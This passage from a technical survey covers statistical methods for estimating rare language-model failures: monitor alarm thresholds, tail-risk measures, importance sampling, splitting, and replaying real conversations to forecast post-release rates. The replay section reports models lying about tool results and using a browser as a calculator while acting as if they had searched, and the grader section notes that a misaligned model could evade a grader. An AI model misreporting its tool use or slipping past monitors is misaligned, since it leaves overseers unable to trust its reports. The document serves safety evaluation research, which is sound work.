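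*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore describes an extreme value threshold as a fitted operating point, with no certified limit on false alarms. According to the paper, developers should check the threshold on held-out data and account for dependence, uncertainty in the parameters, the choice of u, and changes between calibration and deployment.

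### Scores without a usable tail

The theory also needs scores that can take many different values, which some AI monitors don't produce. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) obtained scores from a language model for tasks such as phishing detection and found only 10 or 11 distinct values. Such data have no tail to fit. Unless the monitor flags nothing, its false positive rate can't be lower than the share of harmless items that receive the top value.

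*ConformalGuard* instead sets thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses only the ranks of the clean scores. This controls the false positive rate without assuming any shape for the tail, provided that new harmless scores come from the same source as the clean ones. But like the rank-based p-values described earlier, it needs about a million clean scores to target a false positive rate of one in a million. An extreme value fit can use a smaller sample only because it assumes a shape for the part of the tail beyond the sample.

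Monitors that reason before giving a verdict can have an even worse problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that moderates images and text, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Held to a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its power. A monitor that gave a label without reasoning had smoother scores, which left room to adjust the threshold.

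### The mean of the worst fraction

A threshold marks where the tail begins, while conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures how bad the scores beyond it are on average. If Q(p) is the score below which a share p of interactions falls, the CVaR at level β is the mean of the worst 1 − β:

CVaR(β) = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ Q(p) dp, taken from p = β to p = 1.

CVaR is the ordinary mean when β = 0 and the mean of the worst 1% of scores when β = 0.99. The quantile Q(β), called value-at-risk in finance, does not depend on how extreme the scores beyond it are. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer CVaR.

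The choice of β determines how heavily CVaR weights the tail relative to the bulk. In case A, 100 of the million scores used earlier rise by 5, and in case B all of them rise by 0.01. The table gives each shift in standard errors.

| Statistic | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mean of worst 10% | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Mean of worst 1% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Mean of worst 0.1% | 16 | 0.8 |

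The mean of the worst 1% detects both changes, though each less clearly than a statistic suited to that change. The mean of the worst 10%, a common choice in studies of language models, would narrowly miss the rare change at the usual cut-off of 2.

CVaR calculated from a sample can't account for disasters missing from that sample. In the earlier example of frequent slips and one-in-a-million disasters, the true mean of the worst 1% is about 101 units of harm, but a test of 10,000 interactions would almost certainly put it near 1. A generalised Pareto fit can estimate the missing part of the tail, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one to estimate the CVaR of an agent's losses during training. If ξ is below 1, the mean beyond a level z is z + [σ + ξ(z − u)]/(1 − ξ). But this estimate depends on ξ as heavily as the alarm level does. For the worst one in a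 million in the earlier table, it is u + 4.3, u + 10.2 or u + 34.4, depending on ξ.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) argue for tail measures in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality metrics into one score for each answer. Leaderboards often use the mean win rate, which records how often a model beats the others but not by how much. The researchers instead ranked models by second-order stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if the mean score of its worst fraction p of answers is at least as high as the other model's for every p between 0 and 1. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last under the new ranking.

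The example is a good argument against win rates but a weaker one against averages. Flan-T5 also came close to last when Nitsure and colleagues ranked models by comparing quantiles across the whole distribution, so its change of rank did not depend on giving the tail extra weight. In their toxicity tests, the quantile ranking and the tail-aware ranking agreed with few exceptions. Their theory is a better argument for CVaR, because it shows that anyone who is averse to risk should prefer a model that dominates in the second-order sense.

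### Keeping the worst fraction below a limit

Chen and colleagues use CVaR to control what a model sends to its users. Their method assumes that every response has an easily computed machine score, but that only responses in a calibration set have human scores, which are harder to obtain. For each calibration prompt, they sample several responses, discard those whose machine score is at or above a cut-off λ, and record the worst human score among the rest. This worst score never falls as λ rises.

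Next, they estimate the CVaR of these worst scores across prompts and add a margin for sampling error. They choose the largest cut-off λ for which the estimate plus margin stays below a target α at λ and at every smaller value. In deployment, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the machine score is a poor guide to the human one, but the system then has to discard more responses.

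In an experiment with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, the method kept the CVaR of held-out responses within the target and needed fewer samples than a version that bounded every quantile with the Berk–Jones statistic. But the "human" scores came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a copy of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues had retrained on biased data. The theorem holds only in the limit of many prompts and if future prompts come from the same distribution.

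The main limitation for catastrophic behaviour is that the fraction is too large: the smallest Chen and colleagues tested was the worst 10%. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a behaviour with rate ε can raise the mean of the worst 10% by at most 10ε. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 0.001, while the targets in the experiment ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. A model could comfortably meet the target and still produce the behaviour 100 times in a million responses.

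### Whether tail shape distinguishes models

Two models might have the same mean and the same CVaR but different values of ξ, in which case one of them would be more likely to produce an extreme failure. Zhou (2026) tested this idea in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. The study compared four open models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings, and Detoxify scored the completions. Zhou preregistered the protocol, which means fixing the rules before the main runs. A claim that two models differ in ξ had to satisfy five conditions:

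- The models' means are equal within a set tolerance.
- The means of their worst 10% are also equal within a tolerance.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
- Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

After that, the 95% intervals for ξ had to be separate and the estimates had to differ by more than 0.10.

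The sample size follows from the standard error of ξ. To detect a true difference Δξ, each model needs at least

k ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

exceedances, where z₁ = 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. The table assumes ξ near 0 and a threshold at the 95% quantile.

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
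| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

The figures are minimums for an ordinary test of two estimates, and Zhou's rule is stricter. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, the rule passed roughly 46% of pairs with a true difference of 0.10. The pass rate reached 80% only when the difference was 0.15.

A pilot showed that a smaller sample can mislead. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to its input embeddings, using 2,000 prompts for each version. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per version, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit in the pilot.

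The larger sample still suggested very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models, but the fit failed for three of them. Zhou then applied the logit transformation, s′ = ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches scores between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. At the 99% threshold, the estimates of ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the fit passed for all four models. Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the upper limit on Detoxify's scores, since many toxic completions score close to it.

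The scale probably contributed too. Most of the completions scored far below 1, where s is nearly equal to e^(s′). If s′ has an exponential tail with scale σ, then e^(s′) has a heavy tail with ξ = σ. The same completions can therefore have a light tail on one scale and a heavy tail on another, so a value of ξ means little without the scale. An alarm level calculated from the untransformed scores could be above 1, which no score can reach.

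Checking several thresholds exposed another false result. On the logit scale, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139 at the 97% threshold. The difference met every condition except stability, which failed because Qwen's estimate changed by more than the permitted 0.05 at the thresholds on either side.

Zhou concludes that ξ did not separate the models, but this is weak evidence that they don't differ in ξ. Only one of the six pairs had similar enough means and worst-10% means to compare, and its difference in ξ at the 99% threshold was 0.095, just under the required 0.10. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts leave only 300 exceedances, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. Zhou also chose the threshold after seeing the data. The study covered one set of prompts, and the protocol has not yet confirmed a true difference on real model outputs. The generalised Pareto distribution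 did not fit any model's results on a second score, based on how improbable each completion was under another model. The highest values of that score came from a mixture of code, boilerplate and stray formatting.

Wang (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in *ERRORQUAKE*, which rates the severity of 21 open models' errors on 10,000 factual questions, from 0 to 4 in half steps. Wang borrows a law from earthquake science, log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm, where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or more, and compares the slope b between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, so severe errors made up a larger share of DeepSeek's upper tail. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang reports that 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes.

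A straight line on Wang's plot is an exponential tail, with ξ = 0 and σ = 0.434/b, so Wang's b describes the scale of the tail, whereas Zhou's ξ describes its shape. Wang's count is also uncertain because it relies on human ratings of only 519 answers from 15 models, which form 105 pairs. With scores from language models, the count was 31 pairs, or 10 when Wang required at least 200 exceedances per model. Reducing the severity scale from nine levels to five almost completely changed the order of the models.

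Wang also tested whether slopes could predict severe errors, by extrapolating from each model's errors on easy questions to its number of severe errors on hard questions. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but hard questions made errors of every severity more common. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a similar shortfall in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where a straight-line extrapolation of the highest risk scores was too low for all eleven models on toxic prompts.

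A developer needs only the tail of harmless scores to set an alarm threshold, so they can do it without having seen any dangerous ones. Estimating tail risk is harder because the most extreme scores may come from a different process than the rest. In case A, where 1 in 10,000 interactions is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous interactions. Even a model that fit such a sample perfectly would estimate that 0.3 in a million scores are above 5, when the true share is about 50 in a million.

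## Estimating a small probability by directing the sampling towards the event

A developer who can run the model at will can make dangerous cases come up more often in testing and then correct the estimate for this, instead of extrapolating from ordinary scores. Plain sampling needs about 100 million samples to measure a rate of 1 in a million to within 10%. Researchers have tried to get useful estimates from a few thousand.

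### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal, a substitute source that produces the behaviour more often, and weights each output to correct for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output counts as the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σₓ P(x) h(x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

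The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's outputs, so n draws from the proposal give the estimate

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ h(xᵢ), with weights wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

An output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the original model gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p, provided that the proposal can produce every output that contributes to p.

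For the standard normal scores used earlier, the event of a score above 4.75 has a probability of 1 in a million. If we draw from a normal curve centred on 4.75 instead of 0, half the draws exceed 4.75. Each draw s has weight e^(−4.75s + 11.28), which is about 0.0000126 just above the threshold. About 540 draws then give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling needs 100 million draws for the same error.

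A more extreme proposal does worse. With the curve centred on 8, 99.9% of draws exceed 4.75, but reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 93,000 draws. In the original distribution, most scores above 4.75 are only just above it. This proposal rarely produces such scores, so the few that appear have huge weights and dominate the estimate.

The error can also go unnoticed. Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million, and the proposal gives the first kind half the time and the second once in 10,000 draws. The second kind has a 90% chance of never appearing in a run of 1,000 draws. The estimate is then about half the true value, while its apparent relative error is only 3%. In most of the other runs, the second kind appears once and makes the estimate about 5.5 times the true value. The average over all runs is correct, but a developer usually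 does only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that optimising a proposal to produce a rare event can cause this problem, because the proposal may concentrate on a few easily found outputs.

Long texts make the weights more uneven, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 17,000. A common diagnostic for uneven weights is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², calculated over the harmful outputs. If one of 100 harmful outputs has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

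### Importance sampling against extrapolation from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any examples of the event. The experiments used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. The event was that the model output a particular token next. The models always output the most likely token, so only the choice of prompt was random.

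Wu and Hilton tested up to 256 target tokens per setting, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They obtained the true probabilities by plain sampling with about 4.3 billion prompts. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model calls per estimate, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Both importance sampling methods used gradients, which indicate how a change to the prompt would affect the target token's score. One method adjusted the token probabilities at each position of the prompt separately. The other took a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the score.

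Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more elaborate version splits each prompt's final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 prompts, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would lead the model to output the target.

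Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to each method's estimates to correct systematic errors, then calculated the average squared error on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these averages into the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
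| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was more accurate, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four to seven. It also needed new samples for each target token, whereas the recombination method could reuse the same activations for all of them. Giving the recombination method many more samples didn't make it as accurate as importance sampling. Wu and Hilton blame its assumption that the two parts are independent, when they are only uncorrelated.

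They still see a use for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an example of the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. Importance sampling would also fail for a behaviour that depends on a well-hidden trigger.

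### Full responses

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling over complete answers to estimate the elicitation probability of one request at a time. In their repeated-sampling experiment described earlier, a test with one answer per request would not have distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from Llama-3.1-8B, because 1.6% of requests elicited the behaviour from each model. With repeated sampling, the figure rose to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

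For their proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the model that gave harmful answers more readily. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blended its token probabilities with those of the original model and could also let the original finish each answer after the first few tokens. Tokens drawn from the original model have a ratio of 1, so they leave the weight unchanged. They chose the strength of the alteration on a tenth of the requests, using a criterion that favours low variance. Stronger alterations made harmful answers more common but increased the mismatch with the original model, much as the curve centred on 8 did.

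The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, tested on 20 questions each, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

However, the comparison is weak evidence about very small probabilities, because it excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and when it does, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high. The paper's lowest estimates, which go down to 5 in a trillion, therefore have no direct check.

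Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, did without an altered model. They tilted the original distribution towards extreme values of a measured property φ:

P_λ(x) = P(x) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can sample from P_λ directly, so they built a chain of texts. At each step they cut the current text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that makes the chain visit texts in proportion to P_λ. They raised the tilt through ten strengths in each direction and combined all the samples with suitable weights.

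The model was TinyStories-8M, which writes simple children's stories. It always continued the same opening, so the outputs varied only because of random sampling. One of the two properties was a readability index based on word and sentence length. Plain sampling used about 400 million tokens to produce 4.2 million stories, but few or none had extreme values. With a similar number of tokens, the tilted chains gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of those estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues consider them reliable only to the order of magnitude.

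### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If s is a score and the event is s ≥ τ, one chooses rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ, with L₀ = −∞, and writes

P(s ≥ τ) = Πₖ P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

In the adaptive version that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes, the samples themselves determine the levels. With a share of one tenth per level, it works as follows:

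1. Draw N samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again, then vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes one below the level.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the samples reach τ.
5. Multiply the shares together, including the share that reached τ.

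Six levels, each passed with probability 0.1, give a final probability of 1 in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the share that passes each level has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to reach the same error, compared with 6,000 for splitting.

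But the copies aren't independent, because they descend from the same survivors. If 1,000 samples carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error doubles to 46%.

Eshra and colleagues used splitting on models they could only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fixed rule turned a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt, so they could vary a prompt by changing the numbers slightly. One event they studied was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000. The estimated probability was 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number of evaluations would find about one such response.

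Splitting gave an estimate of 1.3% for GPT-5.4, using 1,900 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about 25 events, giving a relative error of 20%, while splitting could achieve 12.5% at best. The gain is small because the event isn't very rare. Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four settings, and the average of five splitting runs fell within the plain-sampling interval in all four. They don't claim that splitting is accurate for much smaller probabilities, where it should have its greatest advantage.

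Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the event. Response length is ideal, since a response must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. A yes-or-no grader provides no intermediate levels, and neither does a behaviour that appears suddenly when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Dorman and colleagues say their method has the same need and suggest building a smoothly varying substitute that correlates with the property of interest. If the substitute correlates poorly, the search may go in the wrong direction.

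### Splitting unfinished responses

The same idea can work within a single response. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses to one prompt and pause them at regular intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. They copy texts in small groups and drop some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

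Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished texts look suspicious. Each group might continue with 500 texts, with the suspicious ones sharing a total weight of 0.01 and the others sharing 0.99. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses. The grouping affects the estimate's variance but does not bias it, because every token comes from the original model.

Liu and colleagues grouped later fragments by the harm score, but grouped early ones by the model's activations because a few words seldom show how a text will continue. They compared this with the proposal method of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced the twisted method for language models. This method also selects among unfinished texts, but uses a learned estimate of how likely each is to end in the target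 event. Four of Liu's team had released a preprint on a multilevel version, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, in August 2026.

In one test, a small story-writing model continued a fixed opening. The event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each method had 40 runs, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. The last column shows how many plain samples are equivalent to one sample from each method. Liu and colleagues report this figure only for their own method, but the same formula gives the others.

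| Method | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Worth in plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.62 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and both methods with a learned or altered proposal were less efficient. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their mean estimates came to the reference value, but that ranking means little because the reference value itself has a relative error of about 28%. It came from about a million plain samples, which at this rate contain only 13 toxic stories.

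The effective sample size was misleading here. It was about 750 for the best weighted ensemble and for both rival methods, which would suggest an error of around 4%, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the mean in every case. It measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the harmful responses that a run found. It does not account for shared ancestors or for harmful responses that the run missed.

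Effective sample sizes were 6 or less on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Two requests had true rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, so plain sampling with the same budget found 27 and 39 events and did about as well as the best method. All the directed methods gave average estimates below the reference on both requests, as one would expect if runs usually miss a few heavily weighted responses. On a third request, with a rate of 0.25%, the twisted method found nothing, while Angell and colleagues' method gave more than twice the reference value.

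The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The weighted ensemble's estimate was within 15% of the new value, while those of both rival methods were about 60% too low. The rival methods' proposals had concentrated on stories above the old threshold and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as harmful.

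### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure the behaviour in models where it is common and extrapolate to the model of interest. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that has weaker safeguards, using a parameter α that runs from 0 (only the variant) to 1 (only the original). For a fixed harmful request, they found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, once the rate is below 50%. They fit a line at values of α where compliance is frequent enough to measure, then extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

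For example, if the rates were 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the line would predict 1 in a million at α = 1. If the line were 10% steeper beyond 0.7, the true rate would be half that. A bend in the line could cause a much larger error, and unlike the error in importance sampling, it would not average out over repeated runs.

From a standard set of 200 requests, Pernice and Aranguri took ones that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts. They tested how well each method could identify those that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it beat importance sampling.

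AUROC measures only how requests are ranked, so estimates that were all 100 times too high would get the same score. The importance sampling baseline also sampled directly from the weakened variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. The result supports using extrapolation to decide which requests need closer testing, but it doesn't establish how accurate the predicted rates are. The method needs only a pass or fail result, so it could apply to whole conversations.

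### What the probability is taken over

These studies attach the word "probability" to different things, so their numbers aren't comparable.

| Study | What varies at random | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | One particular next token |
| Angell and colleagues | Sampling noise, for a fixed request | Harmful answer, according to a grader |
| Dorman and colleagues | Sampling noise, for a fixed opening | Extreme readability or text probability |
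| Eshra and colleagues, open models | Artificial prompts | Very long or repetitive response |
| Eshra and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude | Artificial prompts and sampling noise | Very long response |
| Liu and colleagues | Sampling noise, for a fixed prompt | Toxic or harmful text, according to a classifier |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Sampling noise, for a fixed request | Compliance, according to a grader |

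One model might answer every prompt harmfully once in a million attempts, while another always answers harmfully on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Averaged over prompts and sampling noise, both have a rate of 1 in a million. Repeatedly sampling answers to a few fixed prompts would in principle reveal that rate in the first model, but would almost certainly find no failures in the second. If both models always chose the most likely token, a test over random prompts could still find the second model's failures, but the first model's would probably disappear. The risks also differ, because anyone patient enough can get a harmful answer from the first model by repeating a question.

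An estimate for a fixed prompt applies only to its exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling with 100 answers per request confirmed the general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. Predicting the risk on untested requests therefore requires sampling many requests as well as estimating the probability for each accurately.

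Eshra and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the artificial prompts. The probability of a very long response from one Nemotron model was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate for that model partly reflects the filter.

### Grader error sets a floor

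All these methods estimate the probability that an output counts as the behaviour, and a grader often makes that decision. If the grader flags a share f of harmless outputs and catches a share c of dangerous ones, the probability of a flag is

cp + (1 − p)f.

With p = 1 in a million, f = 1 in 10,000 and a grader that misses nothing, the grader would flag about 101 outputs in a million, of which only about one would be dangerous. Even with no random error, the estimate would be about 101 times too high. Better sampling reduces the random error around that figure but does not bring it closer to p.

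Directed sampling can even make the problem harder to notice. A proposal that rarely refuses produces few refusals that the grader mistakes for harmful answers, and those few have large weights. A short run may contain none of them and give an estimate well below f. That estimate might be closer to the true harm rate, but with a longer run it would rise towards f.

A search guided by a score can also find outputs that score highly without having the property the score is meant to measure. When Dorman and colleagues tilted their story model towards difficult texts, some of the most extreme examples were the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the readability formula treats as a very long word. Wu and Hilton suggest that tests over very broad sets of inputs need a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident.

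A grader can also miss dangerous outputs. If it catches only half of them, it halves the estimate, which is a small error next to a factor of 101. But if it never detects one kind of danger, that kind adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that their grader would not detect.

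For false positives to add no more than 10% to an estimate of 1 in a million, f must be at most 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 30 million harmless outputs without any false flags, so testing the grader adds back most of the work that directed sampling saved. A second grader would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two similar language models are likely to misjudge the same outputs.

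Human review of flagged outputs is more practical. If one flag in 101 is real, reviewers need to read about 10,000 flagged outputs, drawn in proportion to their weights, to find 100 real cases and estimate that share to within 10%. That is a lot of reading, but far less than 100 million plain samples would require. The estimate works only if the flagged outputs are sufficiently independent, which 10,000 copies descended from a few survivors would not be.

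## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur after release

A developer about to release a model wants to know how often it will misbehave on the prompts that users send. Sampling methods that fix one prompt or build prompts artificially don't measure this. The developer can instead run the new model on a large sample of real conversations and count how often it misbehaves, or measure how close each test query comes to producing the behaviour and extrapolate from the highest values to more queries than anyone could test. Counting needs fewer assumptions, but the rates that matter for catastrophes are far too low for the behaviour to show up in the sample. Extrapolation can estimate lower rates than counting can, but on weaker evidence.

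### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does the counting. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete what followed.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
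3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and write a grader for any that turn up.
4. Run a fixed grader for each behaviour over all the responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The last step can't reveal grader errors that are the same before and after release.

The team used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after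 the release but finalised them before looking at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because actual rates varied widely (from 2 to 322 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4), and any forecast that puts the common behaviours above the rare ones will correlate strongly with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 with either forecast.

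Replay has a clearer advantage when a rate changes a lot. Williams and colleagues compared it with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They counted only the 13 cases in which the actual rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%), and the standard test in 7 (54%). A prompt that made an older model misbehave shows whether the new model still misbehaves on it, which may have little to do with the rate over all traffic.

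Thirteen cases is a small sample, however. Three of the adversarial test's six misses concerned extremist content, where the test produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. Also, no one can know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the adversarial test in 16.

The team had also preregistered the hypothesis that replay would forecast rates better than reusing each behaviour's rate from the previous model. The data did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66). Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The table shows the rates for six of the behaviours, in flagged responses per 100,000.

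| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The score measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed count, so the most common behaviours largely determine the result. Fabricated facts, where replay did worse, affected the average about 70 times as much as extremism, where it did better. A developer who cares mostly about rare behaviours should therefore give this failed test limited weight. When error is measured as the ratio between the forecast and observed rates, replay was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for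 only 3 of the other 9.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because 200,000 replayed conversations would have produced about 70 cases at the actual rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This removes any change in what users ask, so the remaining gap must come from differences between the replay environment and the live one, such as how tools respond. These differences caused most of the large errors. A bigger sample would not have corrected them, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour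 would have been about 2.5-fold.

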